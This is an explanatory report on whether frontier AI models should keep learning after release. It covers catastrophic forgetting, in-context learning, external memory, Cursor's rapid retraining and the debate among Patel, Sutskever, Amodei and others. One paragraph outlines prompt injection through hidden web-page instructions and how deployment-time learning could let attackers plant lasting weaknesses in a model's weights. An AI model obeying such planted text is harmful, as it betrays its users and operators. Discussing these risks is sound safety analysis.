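# Learning after deployment in frontier AI models: what it would change for the pace of progress and for safety oversight

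## How models learn, and why they stop at release

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Developers set the weights by training the model, then stop training, test the model and release it. After release, the weights of today's most capable ("frontier") models stay the same, no matter how many people use the model or what they tell it. With learning after deployment, a released model's weights would change in response to what it encounters in use. Researchers disagree about whether this would speed up progress in AI, and about whether safety testing and regulation could keep up with a model that keeps changing. Much of the mechanics behind both disputes can be explained using a model with two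 weights.

### One step of learning

Take a model that receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2

with both weights equal to 1. For the input (1, 0) it predicts 1. Suppose the right answer is 3. Training needs a measure of how wrong the prediction is, which is called the loss, and a common choice is half the squared error: ½(1 − 3)² = 2. It also needs the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. With this loss the gradient is the error times the matching input, so (1 − 3)·1 = −2 for w1 and (1 − 3)·0 = 0 for w2. One step of training moves the weights against the gradient:

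new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.5, the weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The prediction rises to 2 and the loss falls to 0.5. Further steps take w1 to 2.5, then 2.75, and so on towards 3.

A language model learns by the same rule with a different loss. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

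### Why new learning erases old

Now suppose that the two-weight model could already do another task. Task A is the input (1, 1) with target 2, and the original weights solve it exactly. Task B is the one above, input (1, 0) with target 3. Training on B alone ends at the weights (3, 1), which give 3 + 1 = 4 on A. The loss on B falls from 2 to 0, but the loss on A rises from 0 to 2. This happens because both tasks depend on w1, and the gradient for B is computed without using A.

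The model could have learned both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 on A and 3 on B. Training on both tasks together finds these weights because raising w1 creates an error on A, and correcting that error lowers w2. With the same step size, the weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25), and settle at (3, −1) within a few dozen steps. Training on B alone never reaches them because B's second input is 0, so w2 has no effect on the output and training leaves it unchanged.

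Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. It happens in both small and large networks because different abilities rely on overlapping weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, defines the problem formally. Tasks arrive one after another, and the learner must keep the sum of its expected losses low across all tasks so far, even though data for the earlier ones are partly or wholly unavailable. In the example, that means reaching (3, −1) without seeing A again. The simplest partial remedy is to mix some old data in with the new.

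### From training run to release

Developers first pretrain a frontier model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, they usually train it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward may come from human preferences or, on verifiable tasks, from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The developer then picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), freezes it, evaluates it and releases it. In practice, testing starts earlier, but the published results are meant to describe the model that users get.

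Developers test and document each named version of a model separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has a section on data and training near the front, then one on use inside the company, and then a long series of evaluations, some by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI wrote a new card for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17.

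The general view in late 2026 is still that a model's weights do not change after release. In Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026), Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni wrote that language models, once deployed, "remain largely static". Tech.eu reported in *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (December 2, 2026) that the models firms use do not continuously learn from what those firms know and need the same guidance repeatedly. Neither piece reports an inspection of a laboratory's servers, and outsiders cannot check the weights of a closed model. The Tech.eu article profiles a start-up that sells a solution to the problem, but Google's researchers have no obvious reason to understate what their own industry ships.

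Developers improve models by replacing them with newer versions. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes new base models arriving about once a year, with further post-trained versions every few weeks in between. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on an October 2025 research seminar, says that the prevailing practice is to retrain models from scratch as new data arrives, and that this is unsustainable.

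Forgetting is one reason developers accept the expense. Another is that users are unreliable teachers. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones might erode its earlier training through the volume of their feedback. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes a slower attack. Attackers can already hide instructions in a web page and hope that a model reads them while it has access to something valuable. If reading the page also changed the weights, they could plant a weakness and wait until the model was given, say, the ability to make payments. Another concern is that tests run before release would no longer describe the model in use.

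### Three ways a deployed system can adapt

A frozen model can still behave differently from one day to the next because its output depends on its input as well as its weights. With its original weights (1, 1), the earlier two-weight model outputs 1 on task B, where the correct output is 3. If someone adds context that changes the input from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the model outputs 3. The weights have not changed, and the output on task A is still correct.

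In-context learning is this kind of adaptation on a much larger scale. A user pastes in a style guide or a few worked examples, and the model follows them. S&P Global (2026) described this apparent learning as conditioning on the prompt rather than updating the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated the ability in 2020. Transformer reports that several companies now offer context windows (the text a model can take in at once) of one to two million tokens, with two million equal to about 25 novels. The adaptation lasts only as long as the material stays in the window.

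External memory makes what a model learns from its input last longer, by storing notes or records outside the model and putting the relevant ones back into the input later. Transformer explains that Claude's apparent memory of its users works this way, with the chat information kept in a separate database. The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a more ambitious version on two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. After each task, the system turned the outcome or a user's correction into a plain-language rule and stored it. Success rates started level with and without the memory, then rose over repeated trials with it and stayed flat without it. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but the design shows that a system can improve with use while its weights stay fixed.

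People can read notes, edit them and hand them to another model, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) observes. But when the memory is one growing file, the model has to process more and more text for every query, a problem the paper aims to reduce.

Weight updates are the remaining route, and the only one that this report calls learning after deployment from here on. They change the function itself, so the effect needs no room in the input. They are also much harder to undo. An operator can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights means altering the weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that nobody knows how to do that reliably. The toy model gives some idea why. After training on B, w1 is 3, and nothing about that number shows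 which lesson produced it. An operator can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that discards everything the model has learned since.

Systems can combine learning in context with learning in the weights. Kanan and colleagues thought it promising to let a model adapt quickly through its context and transfer what it learns into its weights from time to time.

### Four choices

"Learning after deployment" covers arrangements that have little in common except that the model's weights keep changing. They differ in what changes, how often, whether the change is shared, and who approves it.

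Training can change every weight in the model or only a small part of them. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares the storage an adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video. Adapters work well for small adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

The time between model updates varies widely. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, wrote that most other providers release a new model every few months, while some experimental methods adjust some weights on each new input. Cursor falls between the two and is the clearest commercial exception to the slower schedule. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, in rounds of about five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens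 from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, computes an adjustment to all the weights, and tests the new version. If nothing important has got worse, Cursor releases it.

*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* states that no one yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Cursor's Composer is not strictly an exception, since each checkpoint is frozen while people use it. But Cursor completes the whole sequence of training, freezing, testing and release in an afternoon, so the distinction may do little to reassure anyone who has to oversee such a system.

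Composer's updates are also pooled, so what the model learns from one programmer's session reaches other users. The start-up Trajectory keeps each customer's updates separate. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers take an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), connect it to their own applications and retrain it on their own feedback, so that a legal-software firm such as Harvey can have a model that specialises in contracts. Pooling spreads both mistakes and improvements to all users, while a mistake in a private update affects only one customer.

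A person or a system must also decide whether an update goes live. At Cursor, a new checkpoint must first pass the test suites. Trajectory's founders say that keeping people in control of the process makes their approach safer than unsupervised self-improvement. The decision is more pressing when a model produces its own changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. No one has independently replicated the experiment yet. The researchers want a person to approve every version that a model makes of itself.

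### Online learning and continual learning

People in this debate often confuse online learning with continual learning. In online learning, a model updates on single examples or small batches as they arrive, instead of in one large run. The task may never change. A spam filter that adjusts itself after every message is an online learner even if spam looks the same for years. In continual learning, the data change over time, and the model must learn from new data without losing what it learned before. A developer who trains a model on a new body of text once a year and takes care to preserve its earlier skills is doing continual learning but not online learning.

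Public discussion uses the terms even more broadly. Lawfare treats continual learning as another name for "test-time training", which is strictly one family of methods for changing weights during use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies the term to memory, agents that revise their own instructions and weight updates, as long as experience produces a lasting improvement. The Memory Company calls its stored rules continual learning too. Only some of this is salesmanship. Customers who want a system to stop repeating a mistake have little reason to care where the correction is stored, and Hou and colleagues deliberately widen the academic definition to include memory and reusable skills outside the model. But the location matters a great deal for oversight, because a claim that "continual learning is nearly solved" may mean better note-taking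 by a frozen model or a model whose weights no longer match the ones that were tested.

### Scaling and paradigms

"Scaling" has changed meaning as well. It used to mean larger pretraining, with more weights, more text and longer runs. Developers then added reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and more computation at run time, for instance by having the model reason at length before answering. They still use pretraining alongside these newer methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September flagship, credited work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended.

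Laboratory leaders use "paradigm" to mean a recipe of this sort for turning computation into ability, and "the next paradigm" to mean whatever recipe comes after these. Every recipe so far ends with a frozen model. Reinforcement learning ends by release, and Hou and colleagues point out that extra computation at run time can improve the answer to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged. Learning after deployment is one candidate for the next paradigm. When one person says scaling is running out and another says it has years to go, they may not be contradicting each other, because the first may mean only pretraining while the second counts everything developers have added since.

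## The view that learning on the job is the missing ability

Continual learning often comes first when researchers list what AI still lacks, according to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The strongest proponents of this view think a model that can learn from its work would be worth far more than a frozen one that starts out knowing more. They often treat three claims as one: that a model's weights must change while it is in use, that it must learn from far fewer examples than models now need, and that it must choose what to learn. Any of these could be true without the others, and most arguments for the view depend on only one or two.

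### What experience at work provides

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, which impressed him, but they never got better. His human editors did, because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. Users can only reword a model's instructions, which doesn't produce the same improvement, so a model may handle many separate tasks and still be unable to do the job they belong to. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told Patel to expect white-collar work to be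 automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought that in that case less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel compared the user to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another student who has never played. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He accepted that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a joint essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became useful. But the improvement was lost when the session ended, and automatic summaries preserved it badly. The coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

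Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models usually failed for other reasons. In mid-2025, they could not match what a person does in three hours of software engineering, which he attributed to confusion and difficulty working independently. A person learns little about a job in three hours, so the lack of on-the-job learning could hardly explain those failures. He also suspected that some simple extra training would fix the models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks. His first argument weakens as models take on longer projects, in which a human worker would have time to learn.

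### Work that nobody can replay

By June 2026 the leading laboratories were betting that a model trained with reinforcement learning on millions of verifiable tasks would also cope with unfamiliar work. Patel answered in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this training needs tasks that a developer can both check and run repeatedly from the same starting point.

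Programming allows this because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software with a feature missing, let them all try to add it, and reinforce whatever worked. Ordering goods online is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build replicas of popular websites, though this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have learned to operate computers more slowly than they have learned to program. He acknowledges other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data and the length of video, which takes up about a million tokens an hour. He also expects models to build the replicas themselves before long, so computer use is a good illustration of his point but weaker as proof.

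Patel's main examples are starting a company, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected. An agent can practise these only by acting in the world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun a campaign thousands of times with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered. He concludes that a model must learn such skills from scarce experience that happens once, most of which comes after release.

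The conclusion fails if practice on replayable tasks carries over well enough to other work. Patel gives the example of a model trained only on such tasks that could enter Texas politics in 1948 and guide Lyndon Johnson to his Senate seat better than Johnson's own judgement did. He calls whether this could happen an open empirical question. His evidence against it is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since it concerns the length of the input and not the transfer of skill from programming to politics. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined the related claim that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concluded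 that data shortages would slow but not prevent an explosive acceleration of AI progress.

Patel also argues that laboratories waste a chance to learn from use. He estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet what goes on inside customers' organisations, what they want from the model and which mistakes it makes there are things a developer can learn only from real use. Patel likens the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and gets more and more classroom exercises instead. Some developers already use part of this information, as Cursor does when it retrains Composer on users' sessions.

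David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reach a similar position by asking where new knowledge will come from. Crouse (2025) reported on their essay, a chapter of a forthcoming MIT Press book, in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, and Sutton presented its ideas in a talk released by his institute, Amii, as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). *Learning from experience* (2026) summarises their premises: AI developers have used up most of the best human data, progress from adding more is slowing, and no existing text contains discoveries that nobody has made yet. Silver and Sutton conclude that agents should learn continually from data they generate by interacting with their environment. They expect this experience eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in VentureBeat's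 *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*).

These premises support learning from experience, but the experience could come before release. During training, a model can practise mathematics with a program checking its proofs, and so generate data that no human wrote. Silver and Sutton's case for learning after deployment depends more on what they call streams. They want an agent to have one long, continuous experience instead of a series of unconnected conversations, so that it can pursue long-term goals and adapt as its surroundings change. An agent frozen at release could keep learning from such a stream only through its context or notes.

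### Why the lessons would have to reach the weights

Patel's reason for insisting on the weights is partly a matter of storage. As a language model reads, it keeps a record of intermediate results for each token, known as the KV cache, and consults it when producing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. Its weights take up 16 bits each and came from training on 15 trillion tokens, so they hold an average of

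70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per training token.

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that a cache growing this fast could not hold what a model learns from ever more users. He also thinks compression improves learning, because a learner forced to discard most of the detail has to find the general lesson. The 35 million figure exaggerates the practical difficulty, since developers are already finding ways to shrink the cache, and those who favour longer contexts expect it to shrink further.

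In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes asks whether imitating a learner could teach a model to go on learning, a problem that more storage would not solve. His examples of real continual learning are the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Each has one rule for choosing an action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later actions are better. Both began with random weights and became expert without copying an expert. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly by imitation in pretraining.

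Suppose developers train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as that network improves at the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep improving as the Q-network would have, the transformer must work out what a long series of weight changes would have done to that network, without changing its own weights.

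In the two-weight model from the previous section, training on task B moved w1 from 1 towards 3, and each step started from the result of the last. An imitator could skip the intermediate steps, because a formula gives the weight after t steps:

w1 = 3 − 2 × (½)^t

Byrnes's argument assumes that there is no shortcut for predicting how a large learner will change that is simple enough for a transformer to find and use. Without one, the only practical way to find the result of a million learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it. He allows that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation could succeed, and that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight updates. In his human example, a man called Joe spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can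 imitate Joe before or after that month, but cannot imitate how he changed in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

Byrnes proposes training a language model on data that contain no trace of linear algebra, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context and asking it hard questions that the books do not answer. He predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and the model reads every page with the same weights and a fixed number of layers, whereas a student who spends weeks on a textbook reads the later chapters with a brain changed by the earlier ones.

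One reader objected that a model can read what it writes as it reasons. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself a good explanation and build on that, so the number of layers would not limit how many steps of reasoning it could take. Byrnes replied that the explanation is only more text, which the frozen model must make sense of from scratch, just like the textbook. The reader thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations suited to themselves. Byrnes said nobody has run the experiment.

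Byrnes's narrower conclusion, that copying a learner's behaviour does not give a model its ability to learn, looks sound for any learner without a shortcut. His prediction that no text in the context could make up for frozen weights is less secure, and it matters less if useful work rarely requires a whole new field of ideas. The same reader pointed out that AI research already has well-developed concepts, and that many of its remaining improvements would need few new ones. Byrnes does not claim that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He leaves open whether a separate program that collected data and retrained a language model could supply the missing ability.

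### Learning from few examples

A model whose weights change in use still gains little if it needs more examples than its work provides. This is the central point of the argument made by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that "a human being is not an AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. He therefore thinks AI developers have been wrong to aim for a finished system that already knows every job. He would instead release something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and able but short of knowledge, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after deployment.

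That plan requires a very good learner. Sutskever thinks current models generalise far worse than people, and compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. He expects the second to have the better career, and says models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why people quickly learn to move or to recognise objects, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. It explains mathematics and programming less well because they are recent, so Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning. He says he has ideas about that method but will not discuss them publicly. People show that such learning is possible, although he concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make their learning harder to reproduce.

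Patel estimates the gap in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times as many. By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. The ratio is much smaller if the human total includes everything a person sees and hears, which he puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent.

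Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel calculates that size alone cannot close the gap. He uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so it could reach the same loss with less data. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D to minimize loss, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the last term. Without the middle term, the last term can be 1.82 times larger for the same loss, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. The law describes pretraining, so it does not rule out a different method that learns faster.

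Developers have so far worked around the problem by training models on huge numbers of people doing the same task. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests edits to code, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same aim of predicting which edits the user will accept. A single company cannot supply nearly that many examples of how its own departments work together, so a model cannot learn much from one workplace until it can learn from little data. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel therefore treated continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems.

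### Who chooses the lessons

Someone must also decide which experiences are worth learning from. Patel imagines a simple arrangement for the end of 2027, in which an AI works alongside a user for a week and the user then gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down. The system puts what it learned into the weights only if it gets a thumbs up.

Sutskever thinks the learner should judge more for itself. In much of today's reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows something has gone wrong before the game ends. Sutskever told Patel that teenagers learning to drive have such a sense and can correct themselves without waiting for a teacher's verdict. He thinks a value function helps a model learn faster, but says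 the model could do the same things more slowly without one.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) treat a model's control over its own learning as the main issue. They point out that engineers now choose a model's data, decide the order of its training methods and judge the results. Even a larger fixed dataset cannot prepare a model for everything, because the world changes and keeps producing cases that the data did not include. They conclude that a model must learn from its own surroundings. Since that experience is not sorted and labelled, the model must take over the selecting that engineers do now.

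Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation and builds a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting, and adjusts its behaviour according to whether it reaches its goals. System M controls the other two. It receives summary signals, such as uncertainty or the size of recent prediction errors, rather than sights or sounds, and uses them to decide which data go where and whether the system should be learning or only acting. A child with a new toy may play with it at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions. System M is meant to make that kind of choice, for instance by switching from trial and error to watching others when the system's own attempts keep failing.

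Each part depends on the others, so Dupoux and colleagues propose to develop them together, as evolution did. A set of starting parameters, φ, specifies System M and the initial states A₀ and B₀. During the agent's simulated life, M stays fixed while experience changes the other two:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end of that life, the agent is scored on how well it did throughout, and an outer search looks for a φ that produces better lives. Each life gives the search only one data point, so the search might need millions of lives, each with its own training. The paper offers a blueprint but no working system, and describes fully autonomous learners of broad scope as "probably decades away". Silver and Sutton are more optimistic. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for agents that learn from experience. A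 developer who only wanted a model to learn from lessons that people had approved could do without System M.

The arguments therefore make different demands:

| Argument | Must the weights change in use? | Must learning need far fewer examples? | Must the learner choose its lessons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Yes | Yes, because one job supplies little data | No, a user can approve them |
| Sutskever | Probably, though he names no mechanism | Yes | In part, by judging its own progress |
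| Byrnes | Yes | No, his model learners take millions of steps | No |
| Silver and Sutton | Yes, for lifelong streams | No, they expect vast amounts of experience | In part, since its actions determine its data |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Yes | They want this and would test for it | Yes |

A method that updated weights safely but needed millions of examples would meet Byrnes's requirement but would not help Patel's office worker. Reports of progress on continual learning often cover only weight updates, so they address just part of what Patel and Sutskever are asking for.

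### Sharing the cost of inefficient training

The obvious objection to demanding efficient learning is that a developer pays for training once and then uses the result everywhere. If, for example, training a model costs a billion dollars and people use it for ten billion sessions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session. A human who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth educating, but training a model on that much code can be worthwhile because every copy benefits. Greenblatt expected such advantages to matter so much that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the sample efficiency of the best human learners.

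On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel conceded that developers can profitably train models for common tasks, even at great expense, because accountants and analysts in different firms do much of the same work. He takes the laboratories' fast-growing revenues as a sign that such tasks are worth a lot. But he argued that this approach is less suited to work that differs between workplaces. A model may need to learn how one organisation's systems fit together, how to cooperate with the people there and what usually goes wrong. Few sessions elsewhere would benefit from those lessons, so fewer users would share the cost. Spending more would not help much either, because one firm cannot produce a million examples of how it works.

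How much learning on the job matters depends on how much of the job is specific to its setting. Patel thinks that the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough for earlier software to automate, while software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. By his account, the laboratories' answer is to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Patel also accepts that models already learn from few examples within their context. A simpler solution might therefore be to fit everything worth knowing about a job into the context, where a frozen model might be able to learn it.

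## The view that scale, long context and written notes are enough

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a model whose weights stay fixed after release may do most of what Patel wants from learning on the job, if it has enough context. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that models already learn through broad training before release and from their context afterwards. He said these "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he did not know for sure. He expected them to get models a large part of the way there, and to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue even if gaps remained.

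### Broad training before release

In 2017 Amodei set out his view in a document he named "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he says he has seen little since that conflicts with it. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter much less to progress than computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working as the model grows. His main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and generalised much further. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression on figures it had never seen.

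Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. Patel asked why anyone would build practice versions of particular office programs if models could learn on the fly. Amodei said that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, and does not aim to teach every skill separately. If this works, a model could become a capable campaign manager without practising on a thousand reruns of an election, because skill will carry over from tasks that developers can check. Amodei says he already sees substantial transfer. He also says that his one fundamental doubt, even over ten years, concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, which is close to the work Patel has in mind.

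Amodei accepts that models need far more text than people do, which he calls a puzzle but guesses doesn't matter. A brain starts life with structure that evolution supplied, while a language model starts with random weights, so he places training somewhere between human evolution and a human lifetime of learning. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this account, comparing trillions of training tokens with a childhood is unfair, and a better test is how quickly a trained model learns from text in its context. The analogy does not resolve Sutskever's objection, because evolution did not prepare people for programming either, yet some learn it quickly.

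### The example of programming

A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context at the start of a session. Amodei says that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of people's main complaints about it. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code.

Patel objected that programming is a special case because a codebase already records most of what a newcomer needs, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if reading the code gives a model what a person would have spent months learning, context has replaced learning on the job. Their underlying disagreement is about how much of a job has been, or could be, written down.

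Patel's example was a video editor who spends months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei thought a model could learn these by using a computer as a person does. It could watch the old interviews, read viewers' comments on them, go through the edit history and ask the staff questions. This depends on models becoming reliable at operating computers. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. He gave about even odds that within one to three years Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after six months in the job. Patel replied that better computer use would not resolve his earlier complaint, because he could not coach a model even on text-only work.

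Even in programming, the evidence for this view is mixed. Coding agents reread the entire codebase in every new session, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Parth Asawa, who builds tests of whether AI systems learn from experience. Rereading is tolerable if it takes little time and compute, but it recovers only what is in the files. Patel also brought up a 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked on repositories they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but by his account their output fell by about 20%. One possible explanation is that the developers knew things about the projects that the files didn't contain, though the trial did not isolate this cause. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.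 Anthropic sells these models, and his figures are for productivity in general. A model could save its users a lot of time and still lack something a colleague would have learned.

### Why quality falls in long contexts

Six months of work would fill a context far longer than the million tokens Amodei had in mind, and users report that models get worse at using their input as it grows. Amodei attributes this decline to developers who let customers use longer inputs than the model was trained on. The model still works on those inputs, but less well. He therefore regards the decline as an engineering problem, which developers can solve by training on longer inputs and finding enough memory to serve them.

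A simplified calculation shows why training length matters. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through attention, which scores each one for relevance and converts the scores into shares of a fixed total. Suppose one token out of n matters, and its score is higher than all the others by s. Its share is then

e^s ÷ (e^s + n − 1)

With s = 10, the relevant token gets 18% of the total in a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.2% in one of 10 million, because the additional irrelevant tokens each take a small share. Raising s to about 14.6 would restore the 18%. Training on inputs of 10 million tokens would push the model towards such a score, but training only on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens would not.

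So Amodei's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Patel suggested that using longer training examples would mean training on fewer of them for the same computation, but he did not pursue the point. Amodei said he could no longer follow the details of how his company serves long contexts. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One method he mentioned was lengthening the context, so what he would count as a solution might not involve changing the model's weights.

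### The cost of storing six months of work

The size of the KV cache for a long context is easy to calculate. For each token, every layer of a transformer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge its relevance, and a value, which carries the information they take from it. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each key or value is a list of 128 numbers and each number takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs

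2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The result matches Llama 3 70B's 320 kilobytes per token. If an assistant reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day for 125 working days, about six months, it accumulates 12.5 million tokens. Their keys and values take up about 4.1 terabytes. These figures are illustrative, and a newer model may need much less. The same record kept as plain text, at roughly 4 bytes per token, would fit into 50 megabytes.

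A data center can keep 4.1 terabytes on cheap disks overnight, but the data must be in fast memory while the model is working. With 200 gigabytes per chip, that would take 21 chips for this one user. Processing the record in the first place also costs money. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* gives the price of Muse Wonder, a model Meta released in October 2026, as $4 per million input tokens. At that rate, one pass through 12.5 million tokens would cost $50, if the model accepted an input that long.

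Developers can compress the cache. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the example from 4.1 terabytes to about 1. Sharing keys and values among heads saves more, and the example's 8 heads may already reflect this. A model with 64 separate key-value heads would need about 33 terabytes at 16 bits. But compression loses fine distinctions, so two similar invoice numbers or two versions of a clause may end up with nearly identical keys, and the model may retrieve the wrong one.

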